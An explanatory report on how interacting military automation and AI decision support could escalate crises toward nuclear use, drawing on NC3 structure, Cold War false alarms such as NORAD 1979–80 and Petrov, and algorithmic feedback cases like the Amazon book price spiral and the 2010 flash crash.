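# Automated escalation between military AI systems as a source of nuclear risk

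## What is automated escalation, and how could it end in nuclear use?

Automated escalation occurs when machines respond to each other, or to a false warning, and a military conflict grows with little or no human decision between steps. The worry centres on the nine states that have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note that all nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). No automated exchange has led to nuclear use, so the case for concern rests on past near misses, analogies, simulations and reasoning about how the systems work.

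### A clash at sea

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis over an island, and their fleets are shadowing each other a few dozen kilometres apart. Both navies have switched their ships' defences to automatic. Dozens of countries have for years protected warships with guns that fire on incoming missiles autonomously, as Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe.

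A surveillance drone from Navy A drifts close enough to a Navy B ship for the ship's software to class it as a threat, and the ship's gun shoots it down. Navy A's software detects the gunfire, jams the ship's radar and sends armed drones towards the ship. Navy B's software classes the jamming as the start of a missile attack and fires on the ships that launched the drones. By then three minutes have passed, and the admirals know that there is shooting but not who started it.

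A flash war is a conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen before people can stop it (the name comes from the "flash crashes" of stock markets). Whether it grows depends on the feedback gain, the factor by which each round of action and reaction multiplies the last. Over ten rounds, a gain of 1.5 makes the exchange about 58 times as large, while a gain of 0.8 shrinks it to about a tenth of its original size. If each round takes fifteen seconds, ten rounds take two and a half minutes.

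So far the fight is conventional. Now suppose that a drone hits a coastal radar that both tracks aircraft and feeds the country's nuclear early warning system. This sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces is called entanglement. The leader who has lost the radar cannot tell whether the other side wanted to clear a path for its aircraft or has begun a counterforce attack, which targets nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them. A decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides, estimates a 70 per cent chance of an imminent nuclear strike, and nobody in the room has time to check that figure.

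The story combines two mechanisms that Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish in *Computer says, "war"*. In one, autonomous vehicles or automated defences interact and draw a state into war without a decision to fight. In the other, software only advises, and people choose war partly because of the advice.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. By some estimates, the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

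The chain begins when infrared satellites detect the exhaust heat of a rising missile and ground radars track it in flight. Computers compare the signals with known patterns of launches and ballistic trajectories, and automatically generate an alert when the data cross a preset threshold. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, add that in the United States at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat before an alert goes out. The Congressional Research Service calls this principle "dual phenomenology". The two sources rely on different physics, so light that misleads an infrared satellite should not affect a radar. The rule protects against a faulty sensor, but less well against a fault in the software that merges and displays the data. The false alarm of 1979 arose at that stage, when a training scenario appeared on live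 American warning screens.

Alerts go to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where officers compare them with other sources and judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it is, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer* on the command of nuclear forces, 2024). The President alone can order nuclear use. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to conclusions that the National Security Council adopted in 1948; the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Advisers may counsel the President, but once the President has decided, they must transmit and carry out the order. An authenticated message then goes to bombers, missile silos and submarines, with aircraft relaying it to the submarines.

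All of this has to fit into the decision time, the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment at which a given response is still possible. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes for verifying the strike and weighing a response. Within that window, a president would also have to absorb the advice that the Department of Defense expects them to hear in a crisis, including how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the objective and what their use would mean diplomatically, strategically, operationally and legally.

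Saltini and colleagues list programs already used in nuclear command to characterise threats from raw sensor data, track which nuclear forces are ready, set out options and consequences for leaders, and compose the authenticated order once a human has decided. None of these programs decides whether to launch. But a leader with ten minutes left to decide learns about the attack mainly from a threat assessment and a list of options that software has helped shape.

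Nuclear states differ in who can authorise nuclear use. SIPRI groups France and Russia with the United States as countries where one leader decides. In India, the decision belongs to a Nuclear Command Authority, and the prime minister chairs its Political Council. In Pakistan, it belongs to a National Command Authority led by the prime minister. SIPRI thinks a collective body may have to authorise use in China, while Singer places the authority solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader.

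A country's nuclear posture matters at least as much as the number of people involved in a launch decision. Russia and the United States keep forces that can launch within minutes, which allows them to launch on warning, after an attack is detected but before its warheads land. France does not maintain that posture, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China and India therefore have more time to discover an error than Russia and the United States do.

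### Where AI comes in

Much of this automation is old and runs on fixed rules. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, is newer and has four possible roles.

One use of AI is in missile warning, where Saltini and colleagues expect it to combine sensor feeds faster, help tell warheads from decoys and reduce false positives. The extent of US integration is secret, but they judge it highly likely that it has begun. Part of their evidence is weak, because it concerns OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories, which consists of research and model evaluation rather than missile warning. Better evidence comes from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernising NC3 and that humans would keep the final say.

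Decision-support systems sit between the sensors and the leader. SIPRI divides them into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next and those that recommend a course of action. Prediction works well when physics determines the answer, as with a missile's point of impact, but much less well for an adversary's intentions, which are usually what a leader most needs to know in a crisis. The characteristic danger of these systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. This bias also weakens the standard reassurance that a human will be involved. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the President and to executing the President's order, but an officer who passes on an assessment without having time to question it formally satisfies that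 promise.

Autonomous conventional weapons, such as the guns and drones in the naval story, need no connection to a nuclear arsenal, but some could threaten one. Uncrewed vessels that follow missile submarines, or software that finds mobile missile launchers, would put at risk a state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to launch its nuclear weapons early.

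The remaining role is in nuclear delivery systems. SIPRI's example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The software steers the warhead but does not choose whether to start a war. The risk is that the weapon could malfunction or lose its communications link after launch.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

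SIPRI defines nuclear escalation as the intensification of a conventional conflict past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical, ending in the use of nuclear weapons. It distinguishes three kinds by what the state intended. In deliberate escalation, the state means to escalate. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts intentionally but fails to foresee the effect on its rival. Usually the act has crossed a line the rival cared about. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act.

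The naval crisis could involve accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. The shot at a stray surveillance drone is accidental. The attack on the radar is inadvertent if Navy A had approved coastal air-defence radars as targets without knowing what else this one did. If the other side's leader becomes convinced that their nuclear forces will soon be destroyed and orders a launch, that step is deliberate. Automation can therefore contribute to nuclear use well before the nuclear decision, by putting a leader in a position where a deliberate launch looks like the least bad choice.

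Maas and colleagues, who follow a typology by the scholar James Johnson, classify nuclear use based on incorrect information as "inadvertent", whereas it seems to be "accidental" under SIPRI's wording. They also add a "catalytic" category, in which a third party provokes a war between two others by tampering with one side's NC3.

### Three routes to nuclear use

Each route below leads to nuclear use only if every condition in it holds. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of those conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have been met. Five conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance, would give a total of about 3 per cent. But a bad crisis tends to make several conditions more likely at once, so peacetime estimates are a poor guide to the risk during a crisis.

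The false-warning route needs no fighting at all:

1. Sensors or software report an attack when none is under way.
2. The error survives the checks, both the comparison with other sensors and the judgement of the officers on duty.
3. The leader finds an attack believable, most likely because a crisis is already running.
4. The state is able to launch on warning, and the leader prefers that to waiting.
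5. The order goes out before anyone discovers the mistake.

Specialists disagree most about whether the checks would catch the error. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to filter out more mistakes by correlating more sources. SIPRI fears that opaque software and automation bias will make officers worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Both could be right, because operators get little practice in questioning a system that rarely errs.

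The spillover route starts with a conventional clash like the one at sea:

1. Opposing automated weapons meet, and both have authority to fire without asking.
2. The feedback gain is above one.
3. Commanders fail to halt the exchange in time.
4. The fighting damages nuclear forces or their command systems, or seems about to.
5. A leader concludes that a disarming strike is coming and uses nuclear weapons first.

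The gain is largely unknown. Singer argues that states hide what their military AI can do, so the first real clash between such systems will probably come in a live crisis. There is more disagreement about whether escalation would spread to nuclear forces. SIPRI warns that AI may amplify the existing risks of entanglement, but it also expects the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, because submarines, silo fields and scattered airbases are hard to destroy together. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, are more exposed. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence, since Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is limited evidence about automated escalation, however, because people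 planned the raids and the Russian government had time to consider its response.

The delegation route runs through a decision that a government takes in advance:

1. Decision time shrinks below what leaders believe they need. Singer reckons that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect late, could cut it to single digits of minutes.
2. Leaders fear that a surprise attack would kill them or disarm them before they could respond.
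3. The state gives software the authority to launch, or human approval decays into a formality.
4. The software errs, or meets a situation that its designers did not foresee.
5. Nobody overrides it.

Singer thinks no government will hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, because political leaders do not surrender the largest decision of their lives. He points out that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 that AI should never have launch authority. Maas and colleagues likewise find few states with any serious interest in automated launch. They also describe Perimeter, a late-Soviet system that, once switched on in a crisis, would launch the arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors registered a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Perimeter shows that a nuclear power was willing to automate most of the launch chain, though it kept a few human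 operators in it. A less obvious handover, in which a person still approves the launch but no longer really judges whether it is justified, is harder to rule out by treaty or by appeal to leaders' unwillingness to give up the decision.

The main positions in the debate emphasize different links between AI and nuclear risk. Maas and colleagues see the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons as a serious new danger, with far more potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. Singer argues that AI mainly amplifies human error, making people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, misperception and haste. Saltini and colleagues set out, alongside Strategic Command's plans, the hopeful view that AI could make warning more reliable and give leaders a clearer picture while they still have time to deliberate.

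## What happened when Cold War warning computers raised false alarms?

Several false alarms during the Cold War tested the checks in American and Soviet warning systems. The best-documented cases occurred at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980.

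### How common were false alarms?

Four American command posts watched for missiles: NORAD; Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. When a sensor picked up something odd, duty officers at these posts held a "missile display conference" to work out what it was. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a "missile attack conference" with the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences for the Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

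| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, the command posts held about twelve routine conferences a day. Infrared satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a missile, so they also picked up similar signals from other events in the atmosphere and on the ground. Crews also called conferences whenever they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce strange data. Computer and communications faults were a separate source of error. NORAD's spokesmen thought these faults happened two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded them before June 1980.

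Real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon wrongly identified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom told Brzezinski in a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the radar had reported the missile "with high confidence" and predicted that it would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. The episode left him wondering how to spend the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the cause was a Soviet missile on a training flight from the Kuril Islands. Odom explained in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that its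 possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Faults in NORAD's own computers caused the other two conferences, on 9 November and 3 June. An earlier false alarm, in June 1978, also came from a computer mistake, which took seven minutes to trace to a radar system called PARCS. That radar came late in the warning sequence, so Odom thought from the start that an attack was very unlikely (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*).

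### 9 November 1979

NORAD processed its warnings on the 427M computer system. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the system (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). NORAD relied on 427M while still developing it, and tested new software on the computers that handled live warnings. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified papers, NORAD officials had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one because of a lack of funds.

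Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a false alarm at NORAD in a secret memo to President Jimmy Carter (*NORAD False Alarm*, with a covering note by Odom, 1979). The alarm began when a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. In the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

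Doubts arose within the first minute. The false data had entered the system downstream of the sensors, and some sensors also reported directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so officers there could compare the two sets of data. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

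The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer timeline, in which the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way. The conference may have reached its view before NORAD made its formal assessment, which could explain the difference between the two figures.

NORAD meanwhile launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) reports that both forces were on full alert. But Brown told Carter in his memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated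 and no nuclear force had been ordered to raise its alert. Brown had reasons to sound reassuring, but his memo was secret, he wrote it within two weeks of the event, and he admitted in it that the fighters and the command post had taken off. Bomber crews did start their engines during a false alarm in June 1980, so later writers may have confused the two alarms.

Official papers suggest that test data caused the error. GAO found that test scenario data had got into the online computers, and the National Security Archive describes simulation software, then in use to test 427M, that "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. Nobody established how this happened. Four months later General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had erred, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure exactly. The usual explanation, that someone loaded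 a training tape by mistake, comes from press reports based on Pentagon briefings, and Wright repeats it.

NORAD set up a $16 million test centre, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, to keep software under test from reaching live warning displays. Retraining staff might have prevented another misloaded tape, but it would not have fixed the design fault that let test software reach those displays.

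"This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," Carter wrote on Brown's memo, according to *National Security Policy*, a collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that the memo did not make clear to him what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had meanwhile written to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, thought the letter was the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow's worry was understandable. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency in handling them disturbed him.

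### 3 and 6 June 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, while the duty controller sent alert crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. The same display then showed Soviet land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

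Hart and Goldwater traced the error to the last stage of NORAD's processing, a communications multiplexer that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent those posts filler messages to check that the lines were open. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the multiplexer randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so "000" might arrive as "002" or "200". NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages and could not see what the other posts were seeing.

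All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. This error was much easier to recognise than the one in November, when the screens had shown a simulated Soviet attack designed to look real.

Some of the military response continued after the officers knew the alarm was false. The duty officer in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference triggered standard precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. In Washington, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position before the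 senior watch officer told the crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June.

According to that fact sheet, NORAD was also moving all testing and corrective work to a separate computer system. The next afternoon, hoping to find the fault, NORAD ran its live system in the same configuration as on 3 June and sent out another false attack warning. Bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater leave it off their list. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, also puts it below that level.

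The popular explanation, that a 46-cent chip failed, is incomplete. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Even if the chip was at fault, it could cause a false attack warning only because the filler looked like a warning and nobody checked it before it was sent.

To address those weaknesses, NORAD changed the line check to a status message without a missile count. It also added a display of outgoing messages, an alarm that would sound if a real warning went out, and software to confirm that each message matched the data behind it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews.

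The two investigations disagreed about the underlying cause. Hart and Goldwater were troubled that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which helped explain why a system conceived in 1968 came on line only in 1979. They did not claim that those rules had caused the alarms. GAO found no connection between the rules and the alarms, which it blamed on faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. It traced 427M's wider troubles to divided management and to a 1970 decision that NORAD should use standard military computers, which were not designed for real-time work. By the time of GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), NORAD had addressed the known problems, but the false events had not stopped.

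### Who was telephoned, and when?

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. As Gates tells it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

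Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, which would date the call to 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012, and so did Inter Press Service. Kimball (2019) has a nearly identical passage but dates the call to 3 June 1980.

Gates's story fits the June alarm better than the November one. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m., whereas Brown's memo and the Senate report give no hour for November. UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., as Gates does, but may have taken the hour from his story. A later posting by the National Security Archive quotes Odom calling the June conference "eerie" after monitoring it "last night", and gives the number of missiles on the November screens as 1,400, not Gates's 2,200. A chip that turned zeros into 2s, as in June, might have produced the figure of 2,200. However, it would not explain the 250 missiles in the first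 call, and the exercise tapes were part of the November alarm. Gates was retelling someone else's memory some sixteen years later, and he probably combined the two alarms, perhaps with some detail from Odom's call in October.

The claim that Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president rests on a second-hand recollection. If the recollection is accurate, he believed the computers until he heard that other sensors showed no attack, which weakens the idea that sensible people would never have believed them.

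### The alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995

In October 1960, a new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. The designers had not allowed for echoes from so far away. Officers soon recognised the alarm as false, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Relations were poor after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May, but the two countries were not in an acute crisis.

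The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time, three and a half weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board and a few weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles. Ground radars, which could have confirmed a real attack only some minutes later, detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rising missiles.

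Much of what is known about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He had no authority to launch anything, and other officers would still have had to assess any warning he passed on. But his decision is the clearest case of a person rejecting an alarm before a second sensor could confirm or refute it.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They passed the alarm upwards, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow took the threat as seriously as that suggests. Political tension was low at the time, and a few more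 minutes of radar tracking exposed the error by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

### Did the safeguards work, or were people lucky?

Brown thought the November 1979 false alarm vindicated the warning system. He told Carter that redundant warning paths had given people what they needed to decide correctly, and that the system corrected errors before they could cascade. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the June 1980 false alarms. They thought the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged what the machines got wrong. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution that was still many steps away from an attack.

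The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another before people can intervene. He also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces and compared it with the rival view that well-run organisations can make dangerous technology very safe through redundancy, training and learning from mistakes. He found more support for Perrow.

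The June 1980 alarms especially support Perrow's point that safety devices can cause failures. The filler messages that carried the false warning were there to prove that the lines worked, and the search for the fault then caused a second alarm. The alarms also support Sagan's doubts about learning. Hartinger assured the Air Force in March 1980 that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of November, but less than three months later NORAD was again sending out false attack warnings, though through a different fault. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan also objects that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the trouble lay in how they had designed and run the system.

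Redundancy explains the good outcomes of 1979 and 1980 better than luck does. His case for luck depends on the possibility that a false alarm could have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation, which might have made officers jumpier and led them to launch the bombers. The Senate's counts allow a rough estimate of how likely the first coincidence was. If the 69 possibly threatening detections in half a year were spread evenly, the chance of one starting within any given ten minutes was about 1 in 380. On an ordinary night, the sensors would very probably have detected nothing threatening, which would have exposed the attack as false.

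A crisis would change those odds, because both sides would be moving forces, watching each other more closely and reading ambiguous signals differently. None of the five alarms came at the height of a declared crisis (the Cuban missile crisis had its own false warnings, which remained almost unknown for years). Petrov's came closest, and its outcome depended more on one officer's judgement than the outcomes at NORAD had. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, once war plans included an option to launch while under attack, because the older safeguards had required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

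The false alarms also provide little evidence, and no measurement, of how one side's alert might set off the other's, which is the most important question for a flash war. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American precautions on their own warning systems and begin a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. It is still unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the November alert before the newspapers reported it.

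Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger, that controllers might miss a real attack that came just after stray data because they were still looking for the fault. They recommended keeping the command that judges whether an attack is under way separate from the one that responds. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the June alarms, Odom went further. He wanted outsiders to investigate, and he wanted forces and command links that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond at a time of the country's choosing instead of in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

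The "human safeguards" that officials credited with catching the errors in 1979 and 1980 worked largely because people could check a second, independent source. None of the systems used machine learning. Their errors came from fixed rules, test data and a bad chip, and the June 1980 output was close to gibberish. A machine-learning system could make an error that looks coherent on every screen, and officers who saw only its merged output could not make the comparison that exposed the November 1979 alarm within a minute.

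## What do stock-market flash crashes show about interacting algorithms?

Each of NORAD's false alarms came from one country's own equipment. The best records of rival automated systems reacting to each other come from commerce, where firms' pricing and trading programs interact constantly and a few of those interactions have gotten out of control.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

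The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software that based each seller's price on the other's. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath charged 99.83 per cent of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged 127 per cent of profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook may not have owned a copy, in which case the extra 27 per cent would have paid for buying profnath's and reselling it.

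Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact figure for bordeebook's multiplier, 1.270589. It matches the two prices in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, since bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 is 1.270589 times profnath's $1,730,045.91. A full round, in which each seller reprices once, therefore multiplied the price by

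1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.2684

This number is the feedback gain: after n rounds, a starting price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ. The rise from bordeebook's $2.2 million to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April corresponds to almost exactly ten rounds. Reaching that peak from $100 would take about 52 rounds.

Fifty-two rounds take more than seven weeks at one round a day, but less than a minute at one a second. Gain determines whether an exchange grows, but people can step in only if it is slow enough, and even then they may not. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that Eisen watched the price climb every day, and that it had passed $23 million before somebody at profnath noticed and cut it to $106.23. Bordeebook's software then lowered its own price to $134.97.

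Neither rule looks dangerous by itself, because the gain is the product of the two sellers' price multipliers. Either seller could therefore have prevented the spiral alone. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25 per cent instead of 0.17 per cent, the gain would have been about 0.95, and the price would have halved roughly every fourteen rounds.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved far more participants, and its gain changed from minute to minute. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash took place mainly in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

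Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2.30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post reprinting the regulators' summary and some New York Times coverage, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

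The company left the selling to a program that was set to trade at 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of these, but traded nearly 140,000 in the process, a third of the market's total. The fund's program was following volume, so it sold faster. The price fell 3 per cent in those four minutes. As a rough guide, a program that sells 9 per cent of volume sustains its own selling once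 each contract it sells sets off more than about eleven contracts of further trading, because it then sells about one more in response.

Then the high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts among themselves, which CFTC and SEC staff compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Trading volume was very high, but liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, had almost disappeared. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

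At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in its E-mini market for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, this circuit breaker trips when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new opening price.

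Buyers came back during the pause, and prices stopped falling. The fund's program kept running and sold roughly the last 40,000 contracts by 2.51, while prices were rising, so more than half of the sale did no harm. The selling rule had not changed, but the feedback was weaker because there were now people willing to buy.

The pause did not stop individual shares from falling. Trading firms' own safety limits had switched off many of their programs when prices fell sharply. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and a significant number of firms left the market altogether. For some sell orders, the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholders that nobody expected to be used. More than two minutes after trading in the E-mini resumed, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent, according to CME Group figures. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000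 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2.40 p.m.

So automatic pauses ended the crisis in futures but worsened the one in shares. CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers at once, whereas the firms' pauses removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. American exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash, and within weeks of the flash crash the SEC was planning pauses for individual stocks. CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy, told the Senate that his markets had "functioned properly" and asked for consistent rules across all markets (Duffy, 2010). He had an obvious interest in defending CME's performance, but the penny trades support his request for consistent rules.

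### Who or what was to blame?

Much of the public blame fell on the fast traders. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the day's turbulence. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this claim with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, sorted by account. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the three days before, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

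In slides also titled *The Flash Crash*, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash. The finding that the traders' behaviour stayed the same does not fully support that conclusion, because behaviour that is harmless in a calm market can still make a collapse worse. The research is also not independent of the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the research and several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC.

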